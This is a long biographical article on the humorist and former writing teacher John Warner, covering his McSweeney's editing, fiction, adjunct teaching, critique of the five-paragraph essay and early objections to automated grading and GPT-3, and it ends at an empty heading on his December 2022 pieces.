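# John Warner's career: from humor writing and composition teaching to criticism of AI

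## Humor, fiction and the book column

John Warner (born 1970) is an American humorist, novelist, book columnist and former college writing teacher who has become a prominent critic of using generative AI to write. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. It includes large language models, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce language by predicting what comes next. Warner's literary work is the oldest part of his career, but people read him on AI largely because he also taught college writing from 2001 on and had argued, years before ChatGPT's release in 2022, that American schools were training students to produce simulations of writing. Hachette Book Group's *John Warner*, a publisher's biography, describes him as a former editor of a humor website, an author of books on writing and a weekly newspaper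 columnist.

Warner's path to writing began with Philip Graham's creative writing course at the University of Illinois in the early 1990s. He got a B, which he was still bringing up two decades later, and then an A in a second course with Graham. In *The Reason to Persist*, the first half of a long interview with his former student, Graham can no longer explain the B. Warner had become unexpectedly absorbed in creative writing, according to a 2014 profile by the College of Charleston, where he was then teaching. While working for a big law firm, he spent his spare time there writing short stories on legal pads. He then earned a master of fine arts degree at McNeese State University in Louisiana.

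Much of what he wrote in those years was imitation. He revered the American realists of the 1970s and 1980s, above all Raymond Carver, who could make a story out of people sitting at a table and talking. He told Graham that his own characters only gaped across the table "like a couple of dum-dums" pretending to be Carver's. In HuffPost's 2011 *Interview With John Warner, Author of The Funny Man*, he blamed a mistaken belief that good writing had to be serious. The only short humor he knew was Woody Allen's collected pieces and a column in The New Yorker. Then he discovered writing that was both funny and serious on McSweeney's Internet Tendency, a website the author Dave Eggers founded in 1998. He compared the discovery to finding shoes that fit after years in the wrong size.

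Warner began sending the site his own work, and through it he met the writer Kevin Guilfoile, to whom he owed much of what followed. Guilfoile noticed a Chicago reference in one of Warner's pieces and wrote to suggest they meet for a burger. Until then, Warner had considered Chicago his own territory at McSweeney's and seen Guilfoile as a rival. The two started writing together for Modern Humorist, an online humor magazine. Warner was impressed that it had a bank account and letterhead. The collapse of the first internet boom put the magazine out of business, but in Warner's view it had already shown that people would read short humor on a screen.

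### Editing McSweeney's Internet Tendency

In 2003 Eggers phoned Warner and asked him to help with the website, which was updating irregularly and ran humor alongside other material. Warner asked whether he could make it entirely a humor site, which he thought it was already becoming, and Eggers agreed. The site began publishing daily, with new lists every week. Warner also developed recurring formats. Steve Martin wrote the first of the "Short Imagined Monologues," and other series reviewed new foods or consisted of open letters to recipients who were unlikely to answer. Recurring formats are useful to a daily site that depends on strangers for material, because a new contributor only has to find a new addressee or speaker, and readers already know how the format works.

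In a conversation for the news site Inside Higher Ed, Warner's successor, Chris Monks, also credited him with the humor site's policy of answering submissions quickly. Under Monks, the site receives 200 to 300 submissions a week, and every writer gets a reply within a week, or within a day if the piece is topical. Quick replies help the site because nearly everything it publishes arrives unsolicited, and writers who hear back soon send more. Warner did this work while teaching full-time. He remembered evenings on the couch, supposedly watching television with his wife, when he was reading and replying to submissions as fast as he could.

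He could not imagine keeping that up, and he wanted more time to write and a wider range for the site. He handed it over to Monks in 2008. He told HuffPost that his proudest achievement was that nobody noticed the change.

Warner edited *McSweeney's Internet Tendency* from 2003 to 2008, and Monks has run it ever since. Warner's own biography, *About John Warner*, gives those dates and describes his later role as contributing editor. Reference entries and old author biographies still call him the site's editor. Soho Press' *John Warner* lists him as managing editor, but it also places him at Clemson University, which he left long ago. He also edited three collections drawn from the site, including *Created in Darkness by Troubled Americans* and a volume of its lists, and in 2014 he co-edited *The Best of McSweeney's Internet Tendency*.

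### The humor books

Warner's first three books are parodies or close to it, and each borrows the form of another kind of book. *My First Presidentiary* (2001), which he wrote with Guilfoile, is presented as a scrapbook George W. Bush kept in the White House. They drew most of it in colored pencil, and it reached number one on The Washington Post's bestseller list. *Fondling Your Muse* (2005) gives aspiring writers useless advice in the manner of Writer's Digest's how-to books. According to New York Journal of Books' *John Warner*, it was a BookSense pick, meaning that independent booksellers had recommended it. It also led to a small humor imprint, TOW Books, where Warner's title was Chief Creative Czar. *So You Want to Be President?* (2008) returned to politics.

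When HuffPost asked how this work had affected his fiction, Warner said that humor writers have to keep the audience in mind and worry about whether the material is working. Having to cut good sentences every day also made him less precious about his own. He saw a drawback too, because he had learned from humor to move fast but often liked reading slower novels.

### *The Funny Man*

Soho Press published the novel in September 2011. Warner had spent a weeknight at a comedy club watching ten or a dozen performers, a couple of whom met silence or open hostility, and wondered why anybody would volunteer for it. His unnamed hero is a middling comedian who becomes enormously famous for doing impressions with his fist in his mouth. He comes to loathe the gag, loses his family, and stands trial for murder. His lawyer pleads him "not guilty by reason of celebrity." The present story is in first-person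 chapters, and third-person chapters cover how he got there. Warner meant the funny man to be writing the third-person chapters too, drunk and drugged, so that readers would trust them less and less.

The New York Journal of Books reviewed *The Funny Man* favorably. The reviewer placed Warner "among the most perceptive and edgy chroniclers" of a coarsening American culture and singled out the defense lawyer, who lets the prosecution savage his client because the plea requires proof that celebrity depraves people. The reviewer also found the cynicism occasionally overdone and thought the book would have lost nothing at 230 pages instead of 280.

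Kevin Morris, a founder of the new book site DBC Reads, hated it. He found the premise implausible and "appallingly stupid," said the narrative had no flow, and complained of "a poverty of metaphorical logic." Warner had a Google alert set for his name, so he saw the review at once. He wrote to Morris and proposed that they talk about it. The emails they exchanged over several days became *This Is Not a George Plimpton Interview*, published by the online magazine The Morning News.

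The exchange is better than the stunt suggests, because both men concede points. Warner defended the fist gag by pointing to Gallagher, a real comedian who got famous smashing things with a sledgehammer, and Morris conceded that he had no answer to that. Morris doubted that audiences would keep paying for a gag they could watch free online. Warner replied that he had set the book before viral video, but admitted that he did not say so explicitly until page 270. The overlapping structure, which Morris had called a lack of flow, was one of the things Warner was proudest of. Morris said that the book had lost him early and that he had then looked for evidence against it. He withdrew a remark about what Warner "doesn't seem to get," the only part of the review that Warner had thought unfair. Morris did not like the novel much better by the end, when Warner asked him.

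Morris asked whether Warner wrote for himself or for an audience. Warner answered that he thought about readers before and after he wrote, but that very little conscious thought went on during the writing. This is slightly at odds with what he told HuffPost that year about never losing sight of the audience, though he was talking about jokes there rather than a novel. He went on to tell Morris that writing was "the process by which I come to some (usually provisional) understanding" of the world. He was describing how a novelist gets through years of work with no certain reward, but the same view of writing, as a way of finding out what one thinks, recurs throughout his later books on teaching.

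### *Tough Day for the Army*

Louisiana State University Press published Warner's story collection in 2014. The stories span seventeen years, and about fifty others were left out. Several take the form of documents, a habit he traced to his failure to write like Carver. He borrowed a phrase from the writer George Saunders about finding strategies for coping with one's weaknesses. If he could not create tension by sitting two people at a table, he would try another way. "Corrections and Clarifications" is written as a newspaper's list of small errors, and a hidden story gradually emerges between the items. In another piece, the narrator refers to 819 attachments that the reader never sees. Warner first drafted it at the end of graduate school, while reading David Foster Wallace's *Infinite Jest*.

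The slaughterhouse story is the best example of this. Its seventeen-word title begins "Return-to-Sensibility Problems after Penetrating Captive Bolt Stunning of Cattle." A captive bolt gun drives a metal rod into an animal's skull to knock it unconscious before slaughter, and an animal that returns to sensibility has woken up on the line. Warner took almost the whole title from a real study by the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who had inspected plants that were having trouble stunning their cattle. Warner, whose wife is a veterinarian, found the study in a veterinary journal. He was struck by its calm, matter-of-fact description of what must have been carnage, such as workers hanging up a bull that was not quite dead and slitting its throat.

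Warner kept the report form but changed the person writing it. His inspector is an ordinary man without a professional's detachment from what he sees, but he still has to file his findings in the approved format. That format has no place for distress, so the reader has to infer his feelings from what he chooses to record. Warner described the effect as a story "struggling to break free of the form." The reader learns almost nothing about the inspector's life but understands that the weeks in the plant have changed him. Graham reads the inspector as a man who is falling apart, but who also comes to respect the foreman for doing a filthy job as well as anyone could.

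Graham was a friend as well as a former teacher, so his praise counts for somewhat less. But Publishers Weekly gave the book a starred review, compared Warner to Saunders and the Israeli writer Etgar Keret, and likewise found that the book's satire and formal play produce "a deep emotional resonance." Two of the newest stories, "Nelson vs. the Mormon Smile" and "A Love Story," are fairly straightforward realism rather than documents. In them, Warner tried again at the kind of story that first made him want to write.

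In the title story, an army sits in a waiting room looking at magazine photographs of food, and a woman warns the soldiers that the pictures are not the real thing. Graham picked out the line "The idea is that one thing becomes another; then it's not lying." Warner said it was about people's willingness to believe in things they know to be fake, and that he was gullible too.

### The Tournament of Books

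Warner's work as a commentator on books also started with Guilfoile. The Tournament of Books, an annual contest at The Morning News, pits about sixteen works of fiction from the previous year against each other in pairs, on the model of the college basketball championship. The winner may claim a live rooster. The organizers consider book prizes arbitrary, including their own. One judge decides each match by any standard, but has to disclose any ties to the authors and explain the decision publicly.

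Warner joined the Tournament of Books as a commentator in its second year. In *The Kismet of the Literary Web*, the second half of Graham's interview with him, Warner says that Guilfoile, Rosecrans Baldwin and Andrew Womack dreamed up the tournament and that Guilfoile later asked him to take part, although Graham's introduction calls him a "co-founder." The Morning News' *A Brief History of the Tournament of Books* supports Warner's account. The three men had the idea in a Brooklyn bar in 2004, and Warner arrived the following season, when the site added a commentary booth in which he and Guilfoile discussed every match. Baldwin and Womack told the same origin story in *Welcome to the Super Rooster* in 2020 and called Warner a veteran commentator. The contest's own description for 2026, which beSpacific reposted in *The 2026 Tournament of Books*, is less precise, calling Guilfoile and Warner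 the "Chairmen" and introducing them with the words "from the beginning."

In 2009, the site opened the matches to readers' comments. Guilfoile and Warner had been disparaging Roberto Bolaño's enormous novel *2666*, and Bolaño's admirers criticized them for it. Warner later said that their commentaries read differently after that year because they had realized that people were listening and had things of their own to say.

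### The Biblioracle

Warner calls himself the Biblioracle when he recommends books. Readers name the last five books they have read, and he names the next one. He started doing this at The Morning News in 2010, after making a discouraging calculation, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How to choose what you read*, that forty books a year for sixty years comes to only 2,400. When he chose his own books, he nearly always picked fiction about contemporary life, and he suspected that he was missing something better.

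The early sessions were live. For the one on May 27, 2010, he wrote a mock Q&A, The Morning News' *Greetings From the Biblioracle*, which gave his qualifications as having thought of the idea first and having grown up in a bookstore. The second was nearly true, since his mother and three partners opened The Book Bin in Northbrook, Illinois, in 1971, and as a boy he had watched her match books to customers. Asked why readers needed him when Amazon already made recommendations, he replied that Amazon was mostly servers and programs, whereas "the Biblioracle is flesh and blood" and had no financial stake in any books but his own. He was joking about shopping software, twelve years before ChatGPT, but he has continued to make the point. His newsletter's description, reproduced in Newsletterly's *John Warner*, says the recommendations come from "an actual human being" and "not an algorithm."

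That session drew more than a thousand comments, counting his replies, and he had to close it early. He had promised to answer everyone who asked, and he told Graham that keeping the promise drove him to the brink of his sanity. He searched his shelves at home and dug out old graduate-school syllabi. *Reading Is in the Air*, The Morning News' list of the sessions, shows the window shrinking from two hours to one, then to thirty minutes.

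Warner's method is simple, and he has called it "a bit of a parlor trick." He told Substack, the newsletter company, that he uses a reader's five titles to gauge their taste and matches them to a good book he has read. He asks for the latest five because a list of all-time favorites would set a standard that his suggestion could hardly meet. The reader should also have chosen the books freely. In 2011 he mistook one reader's list for class reading and warned that the result might be skewed, though the reader had specified that the books were not for class. Sometimes he asks a question first. He asked one woman who had listed Lev Grossman's *The Magicians* whether she had liked it. She had not liked it much, and he recommended Richard Russo's *The Risk Pool*. His worst record is with his wife, who rarely consults him anymore, so knowing more about a person does not seem to help.

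The quality of the recommendations is hard to judge, because most of the thanks in the comments came within minutes, from people who had not yet opened the book. A few readers did report back, and one called an earlier suggestion, *Notes on a Scandal*, perfect. Others had already read what Warner named, and one needed three tries. A commenter quoted by The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that librarians had been doing this for decades. Warner would probably not have minded, since in The Morning News' *America, You Are the Biblioracle*, from November 2011, he asked everyone who received a recommendation to recommend a book to somebody who did not read.

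Guilfoile mentioned the sessions to an editor at the Chicago Tribune. In May 2012, The Millions' *Delphi for booklovers* announced that the Biblioracle was moving to Printers Row, the newspaper's book section. Requests now came by email, which gave Warner time to think. The live game became part of a weekly column of about 600 words on books and reading.

By late 2021 he had added a Substack newsletter, *The Biblioracle Recommends*. He wanted something to fall back on if budget cuts ended the column, as well as room to write more than 600 words and more contact with readers. He came to value that contact more than he had expected. The newsletter offers weekly essays, some of them about AI, along with the recommendations. Warner wrote in the newsletter that it had over 11,000 subscribers in 2026. He asks readers to consider paying so that he has the time and resources to do more.

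Warner has continued his Tribune column alongside his newsletter, *The Biblioracle Recommends*. On May 16, 2026, the Tribune ran his review of *The Fine Art of Lying*, a suspense novel by Alexandra Andrews. Three days later, he published an interview with Andrews in the newsletter. He asked her how anyone manages to plot a book like that and said he could not imagine doing it himself.

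## Teaching college writing without tenure

Warner spent about fifteen years as a contingent faculty member, teaching on short contracts with no prospect of tenure. He taught at the University of Illinois, Virginia Tech, Clemson University and the College of Charleston. Much of his teaching was in first-year writing, the composition course that most American colleges require. The Charleston City Paper reported in 2013 that he followed his wife, a veterinarian, wherever she studied or worked, and taught there.

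An older biography on a Duke University website dates Warner's teaching posts from 2000, and a later one from the bookseller Porchlight Books dates them from 2001. His own remarks support both dates. In the summer of 2011 he said he had taught for eleven years, which implies 2000, but in the spring of 2016 he said fifteen, which implies 2001. The longer totals include part-time work after 2016. Pacific Standard's *The Five-Paragraph Essay Must Die* (2018) credits him with eighteen years of teaching first-year writing, which would be seventeen if he started in 2001. *You Can't Ignore That a Pandemic Happened*, a 2022 podcast from Columbia University's Center for Teaching and Learning, gives a total of twenty years in its introduction, which must also include the short courses he was teaching by then.

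Warner taught at Clemson for six years, until 2011, when the couple moved from Greenville to Charleston. He planned to stop teaching after the move. In an Inside Higher Ed post a year later, he recalled becoming restless in the third week of July, when he would normally have been planning his courses, and sending the English chair at the College of Charleston a panicked email begging for any job. The chair had two sections of first-year writing without a teacher, and Warner took them without asking what they paid. In 2012 the college made him a full-time visiting instructor, with a salary, benefits, and a contract it could renew each year if it had the money. He was pleased that the dean's office wanted his photograph for a faculty meeting, but he also worried that a college already getting his work at a reduced rate would see no reason to pay more.

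### Pay, and the decision to leave

In his interview with Graham, Warner calculated how much pay he had lost by teaching off the tenure track at Clemson. He earned $25,000 a year for teaching four courses a semester, while a new assistant professor would have started at $60,000 to $65,000. That gap of $35,000 to $40,000 a year comes to $210,000 to $240,000 over six years. Elsewhere he put his sixth-year pay at about $26,000.

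Warner's job was not quite the same as a professor's, because universities also pay professors to do research. But he did much of a professor's work at Clemson. He published two books, got a grant to help start a student-run publication, and advised undergraduate and graduate theses. By the end he was teaching mostly upper-level courses. He also taught more than a professor would have. According to The Tiger, Clemson's student newspaper, English lecturers teach four courses a semester and tenured professors teach two. At those loads, the university paid Warner about $3,100 a course and would have paid an assistant professor at least $15,000, though some of that would have been for research. Warner did not apply for a tenure-track job anywhere until his last year at Charleston, so Clemson had not turned him down for one.

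Warner's full-time teaching ended after he applied unsuccessfully for a fiction writing job at the College of Charleston, where he held a visiting position. After a Skype interview, his chair called to say that he would not be a finalist but had done nothing wrong. In a farewell post for Inside Higher Ed, Warner described the feeling as a first cousin of grief, once removed. The college offered to renew his visiting position at two-thirds of the tenure-track salary. Full-time adjuncts with the same teaching load earned a quarter less than that amount. Warner refused the offer and left in May 2016.

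Warner's teaching salary had never exceeded $37,000, and he already made more from writing and editing, which took much less of his attention. An administrative order had also moved him from a mix of composition and fiction to first-year writing alone. He thought he was teaching it better than ever, but he feared he would come to resent the work. In a 2021 Inside Higher Ed post, he said the risk had been demoralization rather than burnout, meaning he still wanted to do the job but circumstances prevented him.

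He stayed on for a time as an adjunct, teaching one course for $2,850. As a full-time teacher, he had spent six weekends a semester, from Friday to Monday, almost entirely on grading. After getting those weekends back, he concluded in another post for Inside Higher Ed that a contingent "career" does not exist. A tenured professor's salary covers both teaching and publishing, but every hour Warner gave to students was an hour he could not spend supporting himself by writing. He missed belonging to a department. When his colleagues discussed changing the first-year writing curriculum, he had to force himself to stay out of it because joining in would have meant more unpaid work. The college now lists him as affiliate faculty.

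### "Just Visiting"

By then Warner had been writing publicly about this life for about four years. He started when his friend John Griswold, who wrote a blog for Inside Higher Ed as Oronte Churm, was moving to a new job and asked him to fill in. Griswold had made up the pseudonym by combining the names of two characters from a Henry James story, according to the University of Illinois' *Nom de Plume* (2008). Warner did not know whether he could do it. At first a post took him four or five days, but ten years later he could write one in about 45 minutes once he had done the thinking.

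The blog became "Just Visiting," and its early posts were about teaching without tenure. Warner wrote about begging for courses, being grateful for breakfast invitations, and what tenure would have changed. He also tried to persuade tenured professors that adjunct pay was their problem too. Warner (2016) argued in *In their own self-interest, departments and faculty should strongly advocate to pay* that many tenured professors had half ignored the devaluing of teaching as long as it affected only general education courses, which contingent faculty mostly taught. He argued that they could not expect it to stop at those courses when public support for colleges was falling and a senator had proposed that a Ken Burns documentary could replace a course.

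The blog gradually devoted more space to the teaching of writing. Warner had noticed that most obstacles to his teaching had little to do with his methods. He had too many students, too little time, and pay too low for him to spend all his working hours on teaching. Posts about working conditions therefore easily turned into posts about why students disliked writing, and vice versa.

Two books came out of the blog soon after Warner left full-time teaching. He dated the proposal for *Why They Can't Write: Killing the Five-Paragraph Essay and Other Necessities* March 1, 2017, and delivered the manuscript that December. Johns Hopkins University Press published it a year later. Penguin published *The Writer's Practice*, a book of assignments he had provisionally called *Not a Writing Textbook*, in February 2019. Phil Christman, an essayist who teaches first-year writing, called *Why They Can't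 Write* "something of a cult favorite among college writing teachers" in *Against the Bullshit Machines* (Christman, 2025), a review of a later Warner book.

### What students learn instead of writing

Warner does not believe that students write worse than they used to. In an Inside Higher Ed interview about *Why They Can't Write*, he quoted a Harvard professor who complained in 1878 that his students made blunders fit to disgrace a twelve-year-old. He also cited research by Andrea and Karen Lunsford, who compared student papers going back to 1917 and found that the number of errors had stayed much the same. He does think students have bad attitudes to writing, and he blames what schools ask them to write.

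His explanation starts with standardized tests. Graders have to score large numbers of essays by a common standard, so they reward what they can see quickly, such as fluent sentences and an orderly structure, whether or not the content is true. Warner pointed to Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said that the best strategy for the original SAT essay was to make things up. Schools under pressure to raise scores then teach a form that will pass, usually the five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three supporting paragraphs and a conclusion. The thesis must be the last sentence of the first paragraph, and each paragraph should have five to seven sentences. The last paragraph begins "In conclusion" and repeats the three before it, even though a 500-word essay is too short to need a summary.

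A student who obeys these rules can turn out a respectable essay without having anything to say or anyone to say it to. Warner calls the result a "writing-related simulation." It lacks a real rhetorical situation, the teachers' term for a message, an audience and a purpose. Writers normally choose structure, tone and length by considering these, but a student can follow the template instead. When Warner asked first-year students to answer an argument from their own experience, some asked whether they were allowed to use "I." He asked how else they would do it, and they did not know. He told Columbia's podcast that many students arrived at college with only a hammer and found that the job called for a screwdriver or a table saw.

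In a passage from *Why They Can't Write*, quoted in Heinemann's *Why the Five Paragraph Essay Is a Problem Now and Later*, Warner calls the usual methods of teaching writing in school "simultaneously too punishing and not nearly challenging enough." They penalize small departures from the rules and seldom require a student to work out an idea.

Warner's students were above average, by his own account, and attended selective colleges. This helps his case, because their trouble can't have come from a general lack of ability. But he had not taught school himself, and was judging schools by the habits and memories of eighteen-year-olds. He has also said that what happens in school is largely to blame for the crisis in student mental health, a far bigger claim than a writing teacher's classroom experience can support.

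### An A for a course that never meets

Early in the semester, Warner would offer his first-year writing class a hypothetical bargain. Everyone would get an A, the class would never meet again, and there would be no reading, assignments or feedback. Students would learn nothing, and nobody could tell. In his December 2022 newsletter essay *ChatGPT Can't Kill Anything Worth Preserving*, Warner recalled that 60 to 65 percent of students said they would accept the first time he asked. Six or seven years later, 85 percent did.

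His reports from the time are less consistent. Around 2013 he told Inside Higher Ed readers that the share of students who wanted the deal was usually 70 percent or more and had never fallen below half, but that it was routinely above 90 percent in a required literature course he taught at Clemson before he came to Charleston. The highest figure is therefore one of the earliest, and the course seems to matter at least as much as the year. In February 2016, Warner (2016) put the latest result at 80 to 85 percent and reported that only about half the class still wanted the deal when he lowered the guaranteed grade to a B.

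The students' reasons were practical. An A would raise their average and leave more time for other courses, sleep, or another shift at work. Most of them agreed that they would need to write in their careers, but they did not think a composition course had anything to do with that. Warner refused to call them spoiled, and wrote that they were "defeated." They had understood correctly that school rewards the grade and not the learning. He admitted that he would have taken the same deal for his own science requirement. In *Teach Writing, Not Document Production*, Warner (2025) still blames a "transactional model of school" in which an A with no learning is worth more than a C with a great deal.

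A show of opinion like this can establish that most students in those rooms were willing to tell the writing teacher who would grade them that they would rather have the grade than the course. It can't show that students in general had become more cynical. Warner was estimating percentages from memory, across different courses and colleges, and the answers were not anonymous. A student who accepts an imaginary offer along with their classmates might hesitate over a real one. The question also does not separate a dislike of writing from a dislike of requirements. Lowering the offer from an A to a B gives better evidence, because the class and the teacher were the same and only the grade changed. It suggests that many of the students were weighing the grade against the course, as Warner said, and had not simply given up on the course.

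### *The Writer's Practice* and process grading

Warner taught for about a decade by the methods he remembered from his own schooling, then spent the next decade replacing them. His new assignments are "writing-related problems," each with a reader who needs something. He wants students to acquire a writer's practice, by which he means the skills, attitudes, knowledge and habits of mind that writers use on any unfamiliar task.

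Warner opens *The Writer's Practice* by asking the reader to write instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. He got the exercise from his third-grade teacher, who had the children follow their own directions exactly and eat the results. In his college version, which he described for Inside Higher Ed, students write the instructions without knowing who will read them. Some look a little insulted by the task. A few of the sharper ones ask about the audience, but he dismisses the question. After collecting the papers, he tells them the reader is an insect-like space alien standing in the student's kitchen.

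Nearly all the students have written their sandwich instructions for a reader who knows what a jar is and which end of a knife to hold. They did not choose that reader, and most did not notice they had one. They now have a reason to rewrite, and they can judge a revision by asking whether an alien following it would end up with a sandwich. A rule about how many sentences belong in a paragraph would not help them with that. Later assignments in the book come with a "remix," in which students adapt a finished piece for another audience or medium, such as by condensing a research paper into a tweet.

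Warner also changed how he graded, since students who expect a grade for the finished text will concentrate on that. He turned to process grading, which means judging drafts, choices and reflection as well as the final version. He collected the work that came before the last draft, asked students to explain how they had worked and why, and talked to them individually. He also used grading contracts, which set out in advance the work that earns each grade. He told the College of Charleston in 2014 that students who work well are more likely to produce something good. He had no plagiarism cases in the last decade or so of his full-time teaching. Before that, he caught plagiarists by asking them to define the odd synonyms in their essays.

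Warner was relaxed about what students did with this freedom. He stopped enforcing attendance after reading Ken Bain's *What the Best College Teachers Do*. In a technical writing course at Clemson, several seniors who only wanted to pass with as little work as possible formed a group called "D Stands for Done." They had twelve weeks to produce a document for a real client. Their project was a little sloppy but basically sound, and it earned a B plus.

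Critics have asked Warner how he knows that students are improving if their writing doesn't show it. He replies that when he asks them how they would approach a new writing problem, they can describe a way to do it. That is a reasonable goal for a one-semester course, but students who can describe a process may not be able to carry it out. A better test would be the writing they do for someone else a year or two later.

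### The case for the template

Inframethodology's *How They Must Write*, a blog post from January 2023, defends the five-paragraph essay more carefully than the common comparison to practicing scales before playing music. The writing instructor behind the blog had argued with Warner on Twitter for a year before they both gave up. His version of the form has thirty sentences. In the first paragraph, two describe the world, two describe the state of the field, and two give the essay's claim and its three main points. Each middle paragraph has one key sentence and five that support it. The last paragraph states the conclusion, restates the three points, and has two sentences on how the world or the field now looks different.

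He argues that anyone who claims to know something in an academic setting should be able to write those thirty sentences about it. The form restricts only how the ideas are arranged. He thinks bored teachers have forgotten that it is hard to do well. An eight-year-old who solves an equation deserves credit even though a calculator can solve it faster. He would test students by putting them in a room for three hours without the internet and giving them a question they had not seen.

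In the Pacific Standard interview, Warner answered the comparison with scales by saying that the danger lies in the prescriptive process that comes with the form. Scales train a movement that musicians use in performance, but the school rules, as he sees it, keep students from practicing what writers mainly do, which is making choices to suit a reader. He doesn't object to five paragraphs as such. If the form suits a specific purpose, he said, "go nuts." His opponent would never mark students down for each departure from the formula. The two are closer than the title of Warner's book suggests, and the blog's version of the form, which makes students say why the claim matters and to which field, is much better than the one Warner was attacking. They still disagree about whether students should learn to produce orderly prose before they have a reader and a purpose, or by writing for a reader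 and a purpose from the start. Comparing students who learned each way would help, but neither side offers such a comparison. Warner conceded in 2025 that supervised exams are sometimes the right choice, but warned that relying on them narrows what students can learn.

Sentence templates are harder for Warner to dismiss. The best-known collection is *They Say / I Say*, a textbook by Gerald Graff and Cathy Birkenstein, which has templates for summarizing other people's views and responding to them. Its defenders say that experienced writers learned these moves from reading, and that students who have read less should not have to guess at them. A student who uses a template must at least find someone to answer, which provides part of the rhetorical situation. Warner's objection to rules that replace the writer's own choices would still apply if the student filled in the blanks with a view nobody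 holds.

### Class loads and *Sustainable. Resilient. Free.*

Warner's method takes more time than most writing teachers have. He has given the recommended load as 45 students a semester, in three classes of 15, and elsewhere as 60, in three classes of 20. Both figures fit the Conference on College Composition and Communication's *Principles for the Postsecondary Teaching of Writing* (1989), which, as quoted in a University of Texas guideline, limits classes to 20 students, calls 15 ideal, and allows each teacher no more than 60 writing students a term. Warner never had fewer than 65 students in a semester, and sometimes he had more than 150.

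When Warner was down to one course, he gave every student at least two half-hour conferences. At that rate, conferences would take 45 hours a semester for 45 students and 150 hours for 150, not counting the time to read their work. He has admitted that for most of his career he could not do what his teaching philosophy required. He thinks a college is run by "either liars or hypocrites" if it calls writing important but gives contingent faculty two or three times the recommended load.

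His third book on education, *Sustainable. Resilient. Free.: The Future of Public Higher Education* (2020), proposes that the country treat public colleges as infrastructure, with modest budgets, a duty to serve, and no tuition, much as some states already treat community colleges. It grew out of the same experience as the other two, since smaller classes and secure jobs for writing teachers depend on how colleges get and spend their money.

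Warner wrote it in his spare time, after trying to talk himself out of it. In February 2019 he had taken a full-time job at Willow Research, partly for a steady paycheck, returning to a line of work he had left more than twenty years earlier. The pandemic made the job less secure and convinced him that he had more to say about higher education. In 2021 he left the job to return to education. He began writing about the gap between high school and college for Educational Endeavors, a Chicago student-support company founded by his oldest friend. The company was already using assignments from *The Writer's Practice*, and Warner agreed to teach some of them that year to students about to enter ninth grade.

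## First responses to writing machines, 2013 to 2024

Warner began objecting to machines in the writing classroom in April 2013, more than nine years before ChatGPT. That month edX, a nonprofit that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had founded to offer online courses, introduced essay-grading software, free to any institution. The Star Tribune's *New test for computers* (2013) described how a student would press "send," get a score at once, and then rewrite the essay to try for a better one. Warner responded on "Just Visiting" with a list called "22 Thoughts on Automated Grading of Student Writing."

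### Grading without a reader

Warner rejected the argument that grading software would free instructors for other tasks, saying they had no task more important than grading. Academe Blog's *If We Replace “Reading” with “Grading”…* (2013) reprinted five of his points. He called grading "simply the price of doing business," saw only commercial motives for automating it, and thought humanities professors at the universities behind edX should be ashamed. His last point was that people write to communicate with an audience, so a teacher cannot in good conscience assign something that nobody will read. He wrote, "Let the software 'talk' to software," and asked to be left out of it.

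Other critics attacked the software's accuracy. Iris Doubleday, who surveyed the dispute for The Key Reporter, discussed Warner's list alongside the work of Les Perelman, a critic of the SAT essay. Perelman disputed a study that had found automated scores as accurate as human ones, and argued that impressive-sounding but meaningless words could fool a computer. Better software could in principle answer Perelman's objections but not Warner's last point, because a student whose essay is scored by a program has no reader, even if the score is accurate.

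Warner had also doubted that the software worked, but he gave up that objection when the technology changed. In *Reject Automated Grading of Student Writing* (June 2023), he noted that edX had never introduced its grader widely, but admitted that generative AI had "to some degree, demolished" his skepticism. A model could now give plausible feedback, particularly if the prompt stated the grading criteria. He still opposed automated grading, but only for the last of his earlier reasons. A week earlier he had written that teachers who let AI produce their syllabus give up some of their humanity, and he felt this even more strongly about responding to students, which he considered the job itself.

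Warner called it simply wrong to put students' work through AI "without any engagement with a human on the other end." That objection doesn't cover a teacher who reads every essay and also lets a program comment on an early draft. Warner needed another argument against this mixed arrangement, and by February 2024 he was asking why anyone should pay attention to feedback on writing from software that can't read. The question applies most strongly to comments such as "I got lost here," which report a reader's experience. A program can only predict that a reader would get lost, but the prediction may still be right, and a student is better off knowing that a paragraph is confusing.

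Researchers at Stanford Law School later reported that law professors, judging blind, preferred a large language model's feedback on students' contract-law questions to feedback from other professors. Josh Bernoff, in *John Warner is right*, endorsed Warner's reply that feedback exists to make people better writers, not to judge the writing. That is a fair reply to this study, since professors' preferences do not show what students learned. But the reply, unlike his 2013 argument, would work against Warner if a study found that students improve more with AI comments than with human ones.

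Warner has not softened his position. In October 2025 he published Engaged Education's *If You Use AI to Grade Student Writing, Stop or Quit Your Job* in his newsletter for teachers, after a long preamble acknowledging how bad their working conditions are. He needed the preamble because grading software appeals most to the people whose conditions he has spent years protesting. A teacher with 150 students, as Warner sometimes had, cannot read everything closely.

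### The GPT-3 test

Warner first wrote about a large language model in March 2021, in a column on OpenAI's GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. He discussed a test by EduRef, an education website. According to The Next Web's *Who writes better essays* (2021), EduRef hired a panel of professors to create assignments in four subjects. GPT-3 and a group of undergraduates and recent graduates completed them, and the panel graded the papers without knowing who had written which. According to EduRef's account, excerpted in beSpacific's *AI can write a passing college paper in 20 minutes*, the graders also answered a survey about the writers.

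| Assignment | GPT-3 | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| US history, on American exceptionalism | B− | B and C+ |
| Law, a policy memo | B− | One of three did better |
| Research methods, on COVID-19 vaccines | C | B and D |
| Creative writing | Fail | A to D+ |

GPT-3 took three to twenty minutes per assignment, while the humans took three days on average. In December 2022, Warner said that the model had earned a C or better in three subjects and had outscored at least one human in two of them, research methods and law. He left out history, where the model got a B-minus and one student got a C-plus.

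EduRef called the test exploratory, and it included too few human papers to show how GPT-3 compared with students in general. Sam Larson, who managed the project, also helped the model. He left its facts and grammar alone but trimmed its papers for length and repetition. In history, law and research methods, he had it write two papers per subject and chose the more essay-like one, because the other usually just restated the assignment. For the story, he eventually typed "Once upon a time…" to get a narrative, then threw out a version that kept describing the same scene. The grades therefore partly reflect his ability to recognize an essay. This hardly mattered for Warner's purposes, because he needed to know only that a program could pass ordinary college assignments, and GPT-3 had passed three with a little help.

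Larson thought the story might have failed because the assignment asked for memories and the five senses, and GPT-3 had no direct experience of either. Within two years, that explanation no longer held.

### The December 2022 pieces

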